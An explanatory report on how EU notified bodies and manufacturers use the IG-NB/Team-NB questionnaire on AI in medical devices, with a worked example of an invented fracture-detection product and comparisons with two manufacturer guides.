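# How notified bodies use the IG-NB AI questionnaire when assessing medical devices

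## What notified bodies assess and what the AI questionnaire is

*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) is a 28-page questionnaire for manufacturers whose medical devices contain artificial intelligence. Two associations of notified bodies published it, IG-NB for Germany and Team-NB for Europe as a whole. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess medical devices and issue the certificates manufacturers need before they can sell those devices.

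Notified bodies work under two regulations. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers most devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body. Annex I of each contains the general safety and performance requirements that every device must meet, none of which is specific to AI. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, a paper on age bias in medical AI, criticises the MDR's requirements as "rather abstract". It adds that the software guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states are represented, gives no specific advice on the problems that AI brings. The assessors wrote the questionnaire to try to fill that gap.

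### How an AI product gets its certificate

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device declares that the device conforms to the regulation and puts the CE mark on it, without a licence from a government agency. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body must first check the grounds for that declaration. The whole procedure is called conformity assessment.

The assessment starts from the intended purpose, the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for. The risk class and the evidence that the manufacturer must produce both depend on this statement. The MDR has no clear list of what it must contain, so *How AI should be used in radiology* took six items from technical standards and looked for them in the statements of commercial AI products: the medical indication, the part of the body, the patient population, the user, the environment of use and the operating principle.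 One product's stated purpose was the automatic determination of bone age.

Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR assigns software to one of the regulation's four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Software that supplies information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if a decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I. The rule is based on the severity of the possible harm and not its likelihood, which pushes products into higher classes. For example, a program that reads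 brain scans to guide the treatment of acute stroke is in class III under this wording, no matter how rarely it errs.

Manufacturers of most class I devices can declare conformity without a notified body. Devices in class IIa or higher need one, and because AI software usually informs diagnosis or treatment, few AI products are exempt. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) says software is regularly in class IIa or higher. The IVDR has its own classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and requires a notified body from class B upwards. Software that reads tissue slides to diagnose cancer, for instance, is in class C.

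Notified bodies are private companies supervised by national authorities, as the paper *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* points out. The MDR forbids them to offer consultancy on the devices they assess. Manufacturers can choose any notified body whose designation covers the procedure and the type of product, as BfArM, the German medicines and devices agency, explains in *Notified Bodies*.

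MDCG's *Requirements relating to notified bodies* (2025) allows a notified body to discuss what the law requires with a manufacturer, in a "structured dialogue" before and during the assessment, but not to advise on how to comply. Before quoting a price, the notified body must check whether the product falls under the regulations and whether the manufacturer has classified it correctly. It may not look over clinical data or parts of the quality system before the manufacturer has applied, since that would amount to consultancy.

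After a manufacturer applies, the notified body audits its quality management system (QMS) and reviews the technical documentation. The QMS is the manufacturer's documented processes for developing, making and monitoring its devices. The technical documentation is the file on one particular device, with the evidence that it is safe and performs as claimed. For example, a manufacturer training a model on medical images usually has specialists label what each image shows. An auditor wants to see a procedure for choosing and training those specialists, and signs that staff follow it. A file reviewer wants to know who labelled the test images for this product and how the model performed on them.

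The notified body reviews every file for class III devices, but generally only a sample for classes IIa and IIb. A manufacturer with a dozen class IIa products may therefore be certified after only some of its files are read, and the audit may be the only time an assessor examines the AI in the other products. Whether the notified body finds a gap in a file or during an audit, it records a deficiency that the manufacturer must resolve. After certification, it carries out surveillance audits every year and assesses significant changes. Certificates expire after five years, although the European Commission has proposed replacing that limit with periodic reviews in proportion to risk, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*.

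### The two associations and the questionnaire's versions

IG-NB is small. It reported ten member organisations at the end of 2023 and at most 20,000 euros in fee income for 2025 in its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, runs its office. IG-NB's listed tasks include joint position papers and the flow of information between its members and the ZLG, the authority that designates and monitors notified bodies in Germany.

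Team-NB is based in Belgium and names harmonised implementation of the MDR and IVDR among its main objectives in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Team-NB and IG-NB overlap. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) includes the German bodies DNV MEDCERT and DQS Medizinprodukte, and people from both helped to write IG-NB's sister questionnaire, Küfner, Rad and colleagues' *Cybersecurity for Medical Devices*. Seven of the eight people who wrote that questionnaire are also among the 33 named at the end of the joint AI questionnaire.

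IG-NB released the first public version of the AI questionnaire, numbered Version 2, on 6 November 2020. A year earlier, *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019) had provided a checklist for much the same readers. On 14 November 2024, Team-NB and IG-NB adopted a joint questionnaire, Version 1, which replaced IG-NB's own last version, 5.1.

The date of Version 5.1 is uncertain. Bayern Innovativ's *AI meets Medtech*, a guide for small manufacturers, dates it to 3 December 2021. A reading list from the University of Marburg, *Begleitliteratur zur tabellarischen Übersicht*, lists the questionnaire under June 2022, without a version number. The December date is better supported because it is given for the version that the joint document names as its predecessor. The June date may be a mix-up with the cybersecurity questionnaire, whose previous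 version Küfner and colleagues date to 9 June 2022. It could also be the date of a later upload or translation.

Team-NB's *Position Paper list* (2024) shows that the joint version was updated to Version 1.1 on 10 December 2024, less than four weeks after adoption, but does not describe the changes. In Version 1, the associations had left out the specific requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and promised a "comprehensive revision" to cover the Act. Team-NB's *Position Paper list* (2026), which is current to 30 June 2026, does not include this revision. It still lists Version 1.1 as "active", although it has a separate label for papers under revision. It is unclear whether a revision came out between July and December 2026.

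### What the document contains

Version 1 has 189 numbered questions, many of which have sub-questions. They cover a product's life from the first description of its purpose to its withdrawal from the market.

| Part | Numbered questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Competences and documentation | 7 | Staff roles that touch AI, the skills for each role, how long the manufacturer keeps data sets |
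| Intended use and stakeholder requirements | 33 | Patients, users, alternatives to AI, risks specific to AI |
| Software requirements | 24 | Performance measures, behaviour on unsuitable inputs, attacks on the model |
| Data management | 38 | Collection, labelling, processing and version control of data |
| Model development | 30 | Separation of training, validation and test data, choice of model, reproducible results |
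| Product development | 35 | Software, instructions for use, usability, clinical evaluation |
| Product release | 4 | Acceptance of remaining risks, plan for surveillance after sale |
| Post-development phases | 18 | Installation, surveillance of the device in use, decommissioning |

A manufacturer who works through the questionnaire in order will answer some things twice. Two consecutive questions on model evaluation are the same question in slightly different words, and the question on measuring functions appears under both intended use and instructions for use.

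Team-NB and IG-NB hold that AI-based devices can only be safe if the manufacturer controls every relevant process over the whole life cycle, so all their requirements apply to processes rather than products. For example, they set no minimum sensitivity for a cancer detector and no minimum number of patient records. The manufacturer has to state how many records it used, explain why that number is enough, and derive its performance criteria from the intended use and the state of the art. The associations expect to find the answers in the manufacturer's standing procedures or its plans for the product, and they list eleven areas where the answers usually belong, from risk management to purchasing. If an outside firm develops the software, the relevant questions also apply to that firm's work.

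Because the questionnaire asks for justifications and sets no pass mark, the same list can serve for a radiology tool and a blood test, and it does not go out of date each time models improve. However, two reviewers could read the same justification for a data set of 800 patients and disagree about whether it suffices, and the questionnaire contains no criterion that would resolve their disagreement.

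### What force the questions have

Team-NB and IG-NB call their questions a reference to best practice "from the authors' point of view" and do not claim that they are complete or mandatory. They present the text as a response to a request from the authorities in MDCG 2022-14, *Transition to the MDR and IVDR* (2022).

In the summer of 2022, health ministers feared that hospitals would lose devices because notified bodies could not certify them in time under the new rules. The MDCG responded with a paper listing 19 actions. In section 16, it invited notified bodies to work on common guidelines to help manufacturers in the application phase, with information on typical non-conformities and the content of technical documentation. The paper does not mention AI. IG-NB's questionnaire had also been public for almost two years by then, so the invitation can explain the joint European edition but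 hardly the original questionnaire. The associations took up only part of the invitation, since their list contains no typical non-conformities.

Several kinds of text have more authority than the questionnaire. The MDR and IVDR are binding law. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who follows one gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. EN ISO 13485 on quality management and EN ISO 14971 on risk management are harmonised standards. MDCG guidance is not binding, but it carries weight as the authorities' agreed reading of the law. The MDCG's 2025 answers on notified bodies add that the EU's Court of Justice often refers to guidance, which gives notified bodies a reason to follow it to limit their own liability. Papers by notified bodies, such as the questionnaire, have less authority still. *Recommendations on the use of guidance documents* (2022),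 by the industry association MedTech Europe, classes them as documents that interpret the regulations, separate from the legal instruments that the regulations provide for.

One possible link between the questionnaire and the law is section 1.6.2 of Annex VII in both regulations, which obliges notified bodies to take guidance and best practice documents into consideration. It is arguable whether a paper by the notified bodies' own associations counts as a best practice document, and even if it does, a duty to take it into consideration is weak. The MDCG wants manufacturers to have flexibility in how they demonstrate compliance even where its own guidance exists, so it would be odd if they had less flexibility with a private association's list.

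The force of a question depends largely on the references printed beneath it. All eleven questions on surveillance after sale cite articles or annexes of the MDR and IVDR, and a manufacturer without a surveillance plan is in breach of the regulation whatever the questionnaire contains. None of the 68 questions on data management and model development cites either regulation. Most cite standards, including some general AI standards that the associations consider applicable only to a limited extent. Five of the eight questions on labelling have only a slash in place of a reference. The questions closest to machine learning therefore have the least direct legal basis. Annex I of the MDR gives them some basis by requiring manufacturers to develop and validate software according to the state of the art, but someone has to argue that this requirement covers, for example, a check on the competence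 of labellers.

Manufacturers should still expect the questions. Bayern Innovativ tells small companies that auditors ask these or similar questions whenever a product file describes an AI component, and that the file must contain documented answers to all the relevant ones. The associations don't require this much. A missing answer is a deficiency only if the notified body shows which requirement of the MDR or IVDR the manufacturer has failed to meet, and manufacturers are free to meet the requirement in another way.

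## How reviewers can apply the questions to a diagnostic imaging product

Suppose a company applies for a certificate for software that flags fractures on X-rays in emergency departments. The company, its test results and the reviewers' objections are invented, but the questions come from the questionnaire. A missed hip fracture can seriously worsen a patient's health, so the software is probably in class IIb. The notified body would audit the company's quality management system and might include this product's file in the sample it reviews.

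Whether a question belongs in the file review or the audit depends mostly on where the evidence is, because Team-NB and IG-NB do not assign their questions to either one. Reviewers can check test results in the file and working practice at the company. TÜV NORD CERT, a German notified body, assesses the documentation before it audits the quality system, so a file reviewer there could pass doubts on to the auditor.

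The company tests the software on 1,000 images from two university hospitals. The table shows the results alongside those expected at the same sensitivity and specificity in an emergency department where 5% of patients have a fracture, assuming one image per patient.

| | Test set | Department with 5% fractures |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images with a fracture | 200 | 50 |
| Fractures found | 184 | 46 |
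| Fractures missed | 16 | 4 |
| False flags | 80 | 95 |
| Sensitivity (share of fractures found) | 92% | 92% |
| Specificity (share of other images left unflagged) | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 70% | 33% |

### Performance criteria and data

Question 1 in section 6.2.1 is whether the manufacturer derives its quantitative quality criteria from the intended use, in a comprehensible way and in line with the state of the art. A file reviewer would look for the answer in the software requirements. A company might, for example, require a sensitivity of at least 90%. If the software only prompts doctors to look again at images they have already read, a missed fracture leaves the patient no worse off than without the software, and 90% may be defensible. If the software decides which images doctors read first, the patients with the 16 missed fractures wait longer. The reviewer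 cannot judge the threshold until the company states which use it intends.

The measures suggested in Question 2 for classification include accuracy, the share of all images that the software classifies correctly. In the department where 5% of images show fractures, the software's accuracy would be about 90%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 95% there, so a reviewer learns very little from a file that reports only accuracy.

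Section 6.3.1 covers data collection. The test set has four times the department's share of fractures, which is reasonable in itself because the company would have needed 4,000 images at the natural rate to collect 200 fractures. But it would be misleading to advertise that 70% of flags are correct, since two in three would be wrong in the department. Question 14, on where the data come from and why they represent the target population, should reveal this problem. A good answer would include the share of fractures at the intended sites and the results recalculated for that share.

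The file reviewer would also want the number of images, the reason that number is enough (question 9), and a breakdown by hospital, X-ray machine, body part and age. Question 12, on how the manufacturer makes sure it excludes the records it means to exclude, is better suited to the audit, where an auditor could ask for the list of rejected images. If staff rejected blurred images of the kind the software will process in practice, the test was easier than normal use.

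### Labels and the separation of test data

Every figure in the table depends on someone's judgement of which images show a fracture. The questions in section 6.3.2 cover the labelling procedure, including the number and competence of the labellers (question 4) and how the manufacturer checks their labels (question 7). Suppose one radiologist labelled everything from the X-rays alone. Some fractures are hard to see on an X-ray and only become clear on a CT scan or at a later visit. If the radiologist and the software missed the same ten of these, the test set really contains 210 fractures and the sensitivity is 88%, below the company's own threshold.

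Reviewers could not detect this from the results. The file reviewer would have to ask how the company determined the correct labels for doubtful images, and might expect a second reader, a rule for resolving disagreements, and the use of follow-up scans where they exist. The auditor would compare the written procedure with the labellers' training records.

Question 7 in section 6.4.1 is about how the manufacturer documents that it has not used the test data to train or validate the model. Emergency patients often have two views taken of the same wrist, and some come back for another X-ray. A company that divides its data by image may put one view in the training set and the other in the test set, which can inflate the test results because the software was trained on an image of the same wrist. The simplest evidence is a list of patient identifiers for each set, with no overlap.

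The test set can also lose its independence gradually, through repeated use. If developers try twenty models on it and release the best, they have used it to choose between models, which is the purpose of validation data, so the 92% is probably too high. The files alone seldom show this, but an auditor can ask for the log of test runs.

A related question in section 6.3.1 concerns label leakage, where something in the data reveals the answer, such as a plaster cast visible on an X-ray. The reviewer could ask for new results that exclude those images.

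### Results by subgroup and confidence intervals

The company's overall sensitivity doesn't show that the software misses a larger share of fractures in patients over 80. It finds 160 of the 170 fractures in patients up to 80 (94%) but only 24 of the 30 in patients over 80 (80%). Reviewers can uncover this with question 2 in section 6.4.3, which covers whether the manufacturer reports its quality metrics separately for different features as well as globally. The question includes the words "if applicable", so a company could answer that it saw no need. That would be a weak answer for this product because falls and brittle bones make older people a large part of its intended population.

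The overall share of fractures the software finds depends on the mix of patients. Patients over 80 account for 15% of the fractures in the test set. In a hospital where they account for 40%, the same software would find only about 88% of all fractures.

The next thing to settle is how far anyone can trust figures from so few patients. A common method is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible true values. For a proportion p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

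(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For all 200 fractures, the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. The product therefore meets its 90% threshold only if the company applied the threshold to the measured value rather than the lower limit, a choice it should have made before the test. For the over-80s, the interval runs from 62.7% to 90.5%, so the software may be nearly as good as the company hoped, or it may miss more than a third of their fractures. If this group had 300 fractures instead of 30 and the software still found 80% of them, the interval would narrow to 75% to 84%.

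The gap may be real despite the small numbers. If the software were equally good in both groups, six or more of the 16 misses would fall among the over-80s only about 2% of the time. A reviewer could reasonably ask for more data on older patients, or for a warning in the instructions for use until the company has that data.

Question 8 in section 6.4.4 is whether the manufacturer assesses the validity of confidence intervals "depending on input data". The wording is unclear, but one sensible reading is that the manufacturer should check the assumptions behind its intervals. The formula treats every image as a separate case. If the 200 fracture images come from 120 patients, they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate cases would, so the interval should be wider.

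### Users, clinical benefit and drift

Under question 2 in section 6.5.3, the reviewer checks whether the manufacturer assesses, as part of usability validation, if users "blindly trust the product or check the results". The reviewer should look in the usability file to see which images the test participants were shown. If the software was right on all of them, the test could not distinguish a doctor who checks every result from one who checks none. The test has to include false flags and, above all, fractures the software missed, because a doctor who assumes an unflagged image is clear may overlook a fracture they would otherwise have found.

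Question 1 in section 6.5.4 is whether the clinical evaluation demonstrates the expected clinical benefit. A sensitivity of 92% does not answer this on its own. Suppose doctors working alone find 44 of the 50 fractures in the department and miss six, while the software misses four. If the software's four misses are all among the doctors' six, it can help them find only two more fractures, but if none are, it can help them find all six. The company needs a study of doctors reading with and without the software, or a good argument that other evidence is enough. The evaluation should also account for the extra scans and time that result from the 95 false flags.

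The questions in section 7.2 concern post-market surveillance. They cover the thresholds at which the manufacturer will act (question 3), whether field data still resemble the training data (question 7), and drift (question 11). The file reviewer reads the surveillance plan, and surveillance auditors can later check whether the manufacturer carries it out.

Some monitoring plans would look adequate but miss a fall in the software's performance. Counting flags takes little work, for example, but if sensitivity in the department fell from 92% to 80%, the number of flags per 1,000 images would fall only from 141 to 135, which a hospital would hardly notice. To detect the fall, the company must compare a sample of the software's results with the final diagnoses.

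### How a poor answer becomes a deficiency

A reviewer who is dissatisfied with an answer still has to connect it to a requirement, and the table shows how far the references help with this. The middle column is an interpretation of where the evidence would be, because the questionnaire does not specify it.

| Question | Main place to check | References |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.1, question 1: criteria | File | MDR Annex I 17.2, IVDR Annex I 16.2, two standards |
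| 6.3.1, questions 14 and 15: representative data | File | Standards only |
| 6.3.2, question 4: labellers | Audit | None |
| 6.4.1, question 7: separate test data | File and audit | Standards only |
| 6.4.3, question 2: subgroups | File | None, but one supplementary standard |
| 6.4.4, question 8: confidence intervals | File | None |
| 6.5.3, question 2: blind trust | File | Standard only |
| 6.5.4, question 1: clinical benefit | File | MDR Annexes XIV and XV, IVDR Annexes XIII and XIV, older EU guidance |
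| 7.2, questions 7 and 11: drift | File, then surveillance audits | MDR Articles 83 and 84 and Annex III, with IVDR equivalents |

The first row is easy to handle. If the company gives no reason for its 90% threshold, the reviewer can write that the file does not show that the company validated the software according to the state of the art, as section 17.2 of Annex I requires. The reviewer can also cite Annex II of the MDR, which requires manufacturers to justify and validate the solutions they chose for each general safety and performance requirement. The company then has to supply the reasoning or change the threshold and perhaps test again.

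Where the only reference is to a standard, much depends on which standard it is. EN ISO 13485 and EN ISO 14971 are harmonised under both regulations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) gave EN ISO 14155, on clinical investigations, that status under the MDR only in January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) did the same for EN 60601-1, on electrical equipment, in June. The Commission lists both with 2024 amendments that are missing from the questionnaire's list of standards. A draft from July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would replace the listed edition of EN ISO 14155 with a new one after an 18-month transition.

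The standards that matter most for this product are EN 62304 on the software life cycle, EN 62366-1 on usability and EN 82304-1 on the safety of health software. None of them is included in the January and June decisions or the July draft, so they apparently still give no presumption of conformity under the MDR. Reviewers may nevertheless treat them as a description of good practice.

The AI standards are less closely tied to the law. BS/AAMI 34971, the main reference for data collection, is a British and American guide, not a European standard, so it cannot be harmonised in its present form. Sudmann (2024), an auditor at the notified body mdc, argues in *Wenn MDR auf KI trifft* that the general AI standards represent the state of the art but are unsuitable for proving conformity with the MDR or IVDR. One reason is that they define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can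 be positive, whereas the regulations define it as the probability and severity of harm. A reviewer can still use these standards to argue about what the state of the art is, which matters under section 17.2.

"The company did not follow BS/AAMI 34971" is a poor deficiency because the company can reply that it used another method. Team-NB's *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026) accepts this if the method achieves an equivalent level of safety and performance. A better deficiency would be "The company has not shown that its test data represent patients over 80."

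The question on labellers has no reference, so the reviewer has to build the whole argument. If a single radiologist labelled the images and nobody checked the labels, they may be wrong. If they are wrong, so is the measured sensitivity, and the file then fails to demonstrate the performance that Annex I requires. The company can dispute any of these steps, for example by answering that the radiologist has thirty years' experience or that a second reader would have changed few labels.

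Reviewers can sometimes find a more direct reference to a requirement under another question. Section 5.1 covers the competence of everyone who works directly or indirectly with AI, which should include labellers, and it cites the clause on staff competence in EN ISO 13485. An auditor can use that clause if the company has no record of why it considered the radiologist qualified. Similarly, the small number of older patients falls under section 6.1.2, which covers the risk from imbalanced data and cites Annex I of the MDR. Reviewers and manufacturers who look only at the references under one question will miss other requirements that apply.

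### Errors in the text

The questionnaire's references are not reliable enough to copy into a deficiency without checking. Question 3 in section 6.5.1, on response times, cites the MDR twice. The second citation uses section numbers from the IVDR, so it was almost certainly meant to cite that regulation. In the MDR, those sections cover radiation. The question in section 6.5.3 on whether users understand the instructions cites EN 62304, although EN 62366-1 would fit much better.

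Questions 2 and 3 in section 6.4.3 are duplicates, so one answer will do for both. A question on collecting patient data according to good clinical practice also appears twice. Section 6.3.1 lists only a standard beneath it, while section 6.5.4 lists the MDR and IVDR as well. The legal basis should be the same in both sections.

The questionnaire also has smaller leftover errors. It allows manufacturers to compare their data with those of "the Federal Statistical Office", presumably Germany's, which is of little use to a company whose patients are in Spain. Its list of draft standards includes an untitled ISO/IEC 12971, probably a misprint for ISO/IEC 12791 on unwanted bias, which Sudmann lists. Version 1.1 may have corrected some of these errors.

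### What notified bodies say about using it

There is little public evidence of how reviewers use the questionnaire. Team-NB calls it a "self-assessment tool" that manufacturers may use and adds that its text on validation may go into the technical file, while Bayern Innovativ presents it as a list for auditors. Sudmann showed Version 5.1 to manufacturers at a conference in 2024 but didn't explain how mdc uses it. None of these three sources describes the assessment of a real device. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizinrobotik*, Gries, Wernick and Tenbrock (2025) interviewed conformity assessment bodies, but about what they thought the AI Act would mean.

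The wording suggests that the questionnaire is meant for assessors as well as manufacturers. A question on surveillance reports has the note "this can only be checked for products already on the market", and another question refers to "the device under assessment". This does not show that any notified body works through the list.

There is better evidence that notified bodies look for weaknesses like those in the fracture software. Team-NB based its guidance on more than twenty documents by individual members. It insists that test data for AI devices be representative and independent of the training data, and it expects test protocols in general to include a justified sample size, acceptance criteria and confidence intervals. The common pitfalls it lists for AI include poor labelling, performance claims that go beyond the training data, and failure to validate fairness for all patient groups.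 The fracture company could therefore expect questions about its single labeller and its 30 older patients even from a reviewer who had never read the questionnaire.

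## How manufacturers and consultancies prepare for the questions

The European Commission's proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR listed the "insufficient preparedness of the manufacturers" among the reasons these regulations had threatened the supply of devices. Manufacturers of AI products can prepare with two free guides, both written with help from people at TÜV SÜD, a testing company with its own notified body. They are Johner and Molnar's 2019 guideline and Bayern Innovativ's 2024 guide, which turns IG-NB's questions into a table of evidence and advice.

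### The 2019 guideline

Christian Johner is from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, and Christoph Molnar was at the university LMU Munich. Their co-authors included Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad of TÜV SÜD and two people from the AI company Merantix. The group wanted a stopgap until harmonised standards for AI arrived, which it expected would take years.

The guideline is a list of about 160 criteria that a reader can mark as met or not met. Many have a comment with a legal reference, advice on implementation or a tip for auditors. One criterion is that the labelling procedure covers how the manufacturer monitors whether labellers remain fit and willing to do the work. In the comment, Johner and Molnar suggest including data whose labels are already known, without telling the labeller. They add in a footnote that paying per data set can give labellers the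 wrong motivation.

Yes-or-no criteria are quick to check, but meeting one may show only that the manufacturer has given an explanation. For example, a manufacturer meets the criterion on the amount of data by choosing a number of data sets and giving a reason why it is enough. Someone still has to judge that reason, and Johner and Molnar concede that it is hardly possible to specify a number in general.

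The guideline is for manufacturers and their service providers, as well as auditors, authorities and notified bodies. Johner and Molnar recommend starting with the company's procedures, which the head of development, the quality manager and the regulatory affairs manager check for completeness. Then testers, data scientists, auditors and file reviewers apply the same criteria to the product's documentation and to the quality system in operation. This order saves work because a gap in a procedure affects every product developed under it. For instance, if the labelling procedure doesn't require a second reader, the company can correct that easily only before anyone has labelled an image.

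### How the guideline became the questionnaire

Team-NB and IG-NB do not mention the 2019 guideline in their joint questionnaire, but the two texts are too similar for coincidence. Both cover "roles that are directly or indirectly concerned with AI" in their first item on competence. The questionnaire's eight questions on labelling match the guideline's eight criteria in the same order. The ungrammatical question "Does the (software) development plans lay out the product-specific competences (beyond or deviating)?" is the guideline's criterion with "Does" added in front. The associations also call their questionnaire a "guideline" in two places. Purde and Rad co-authored both documents.

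The Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning* also describes the IG-NB and Team-NB questionnaires as "based on the Johner Institute guidelines". The institute gains prestige from this claim, but the wording that the questionnaires share with the guidelines supports it.

The associations replaced most of the comments with references to laws and standards, and they added a section on attacks on the model. They also left out some useful criteria, including that developers have no access to the test data and that all the data from one "object", such as a patient, go into the same set. The second criterion would have directly exposed the problem of the two wrist X-rays in the fracture example. Manufacturers can therefore benefit from reading both the questionnaire, for its references, and the guideline, for advice on what to do.

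The guideline was also submitted to a focus group on AI for health, run by the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for a meeting in Brasília in January 2020. The Johner Institute wrote in an older version of its article that one of the focus group's working groups was developing a guideline based on the institute's own. The resulting document, published by the ITU (2022), covers only AI systems that learn from data.

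### The Bavarian guide

Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, published its guide on 28 November 2024 with the medical technology network Medical Valley and the Bavarian AI Agency. The guide is for small companies that already know the MDR's procedures and want to add AI. Its main table has about 40 rows, ordered by stages and subjects of the MDR. Each row gives a question, the evidence that would answer it and, in most cases, practical advice. The following three rows are translated and shortened.

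| Question | Evidence | Practical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a process for collecting data and validating the AI? | Criteria for the data and an exact description of the process, possibly as for a clinical study | Involve the hospitals early, check whether patients must consent, allow 10 to 20 months for preparation |
| Is there a procedure for checking the inclusion and exclusion criteria? | Documentation of the criteria | Build a database that tests records against the criteria, especially if there are too many to inspect by hand |
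| Is there a reason why AI is superior to methods without it? | Literature or, failing that, a study | Continue the comparison in post-market surveillance |

The 10 to 20 months in the first row matters more to a company's schedule than any other figure in the guide, but Bayern Innovativ gives no source for it. A company that starts preparing in January 2027 might not begin collecting data until between November 2027 and September 2028. If a reviewer later asks for data from more patients over 80, the company could have to repeat part of that wait, unless its agreement with the hospitals already covers further data.

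Bayern Innovativ suggests that manufacturers consider simulated data or data from outside the EU's legal framework to save time. Either would make it harder to show that the data represent European patients. In another row of the table, Bayern Innovativ itself recommends European data pools.

In the second row, the advice is better than the evidence because a log from an automatic check shows that the criteria were applied, which a list of criteria can't do. However, Johner and Molnar point out that the company must validate any software it uses for this check.

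The third row probably reflects older wording, since Bayern Innovativ worked from IG-NB's Version 5.1 and the 2019 guideline also requires superiority. The joint version had replaced Version 5.1 two weeks before the guide appeared. It requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risks of AI, compared with conventional methods. This is arguably an easier requirement to meet for a product that is no more accurate than existing methods but adds little risk.

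The table is also much shorter than the joint questionnaire. It has one row on post-market surveillance, where the joint version has eleven questions, and no row on performance by subgroup or on whether users check the results. Some of the evidence it suggests does not fit the question. For socially unacceptable results, such as discrimination, Bayern Innovativ suggests documenting possible off-label use, which is a different problem. A small company can start with the table, but it should check its work against the joint version.

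### Whether the answers must be in the product file

The two guides differ on what documentation is required. Bayern Innovativ writes that the product file "must" include a documented answer to every applicable question. According to Johner and Molnar, no one is obliged to create a document summarising the AI activities, at least in Europe. Manufacturers can put the evidence into existing documents, such as work instructions, the risk management file and the clinical evaluation.

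The questionnaire's text is closer to the 2019 guideline. Question 1 in section 5.2 is whether the manufacturer records how it meets the AI requirements "as part of the general safety and performance requirements". This suggests using the part of the technical documentation where manufacturers already show how they meet Annex I, rather than a separate AI file. The associations also accept answers in standing procedures, which cover many products. A company that copied its labellers' training records into each product file would have to update every copy whenever someone new joined.

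The company needs evidence, as Bayern Innovativ says, and Johner and Molnar agree that manufacturers should keep it. The proof of validation has to be in the technical documentation. For the remaining questions, a reasonable compromise is an index with one line per question that points to the existing document. Nobody requires this index, but it saves the reviewer from searching for the documents.

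Voluntary questions can nevertheless become expected when assessors publish them as what they consider good practice, and consultants and public agencies tell manufacturers to prepare for them. The Johner Institute, for example, rates the questionnaire a "must read" because notified bodies use it. OpenRegulatory, a publisher of regulatory templates, reissued the sister questionnaire on cybersecurity by Küfner and colleagues as a template. As more companies submit files with ready answers, a file without them begins to look incomplete. Its manufacturer can still argue that it met the requirement in another way, but has to spend time on an argument that its competitors avoid. This is an inference from how the documents circulate, since nobody has published figures on how many files contain such answers.

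### Talking to the notified body before applying

Bayern Innovativ advises companies to hold a structured dialogue with the notified body before they submit anything, to discuss whether their product addresses the right question. It adds that the notified body can give practical tips on the submission and the audit. The legal basis for the dialogue is section 1.2.9 of Annex VII to the MDR, which permits exchanges of technical information and regulatory guidance.

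The MDCG allows a notified body to explain a requirement but not to advise a manufacturer on how to meet it. For example, the company with the fracture software could ask whether the notified body wants to see the labelling procedure in the file or at the audit, or which standards it treats as the state of the art. It could not ask the notified body to design the procedure or decide how many radiologists to hire.

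The question "Is one labeller enough?" is harder to classify. The reviewer can safely reply that the file must show that the labels are reliable. Adding that two labellers would be enough comes close to advice, and the same notified body would later have to assess the result. A cautious notified body will probably give only the first reply, so a company that needs a study design has to look elsewhere, which is one reason companies hire consultancies.

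Companies should also ask how their notified body currently runs these talks, because practice may change. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) lists procedural requirements for notified bodies' conformity assessments among the year's developments.

The dialogue can also cover whether the notified body plans to seek designation under the AI Act. If it does not, Bayern Innovativ recommends changing to one that does, since the company might otherwise need two notified bodies. This advice has become less urgent because the Act's high-risk obligations for medical devices now take effect only on 2 August 2028, according to the Johner Institute.

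### A preparation sequence

The two guides and the questionnaire together suggest starting with a gap check, ideally before the company collects any data, because missing data take the longest to fix. The company goes through the joint questionnaire twice, first to check its procedures and then to check the product's documents.

Next, it maps each answer to a document. The table shows how a few lines of the index might look for the invented fracture company.

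| Question | Where the answer belongs | What the company finds | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, question 3: competence records | Training records | Nothing on the outside radiologist | Request the records |
| 6.3.1, question 9: number of records | Test plan | A number without a reason | Add the calculation |
| 6.4.3, question 8: explaining decisions, "for tabular data in particular" | List of exclusions | The product reads only images | Give the reason in one line |
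| 6.5.3, question 2: blind trust | Usability file | A test in which the software was always right | Repeat the test with errors |
| 7.2, question 3: thresholds for action | Surveillance plan | A complete answer | Add the page reference |

The third line is an exclusion. Johner and Molnar want manufacturers to justify at least the exclusions that are not obvious, and they mark several criteria on explaining a model's decisions as unsuitable for some methods. The manufacturer of an image reader can dismiss a question about table columns in a few words, but it needs a real argument to dismiss the one on subgroups. Johner and Molnar also expect a company that places no restrictions on its users' age or training to document that decision.

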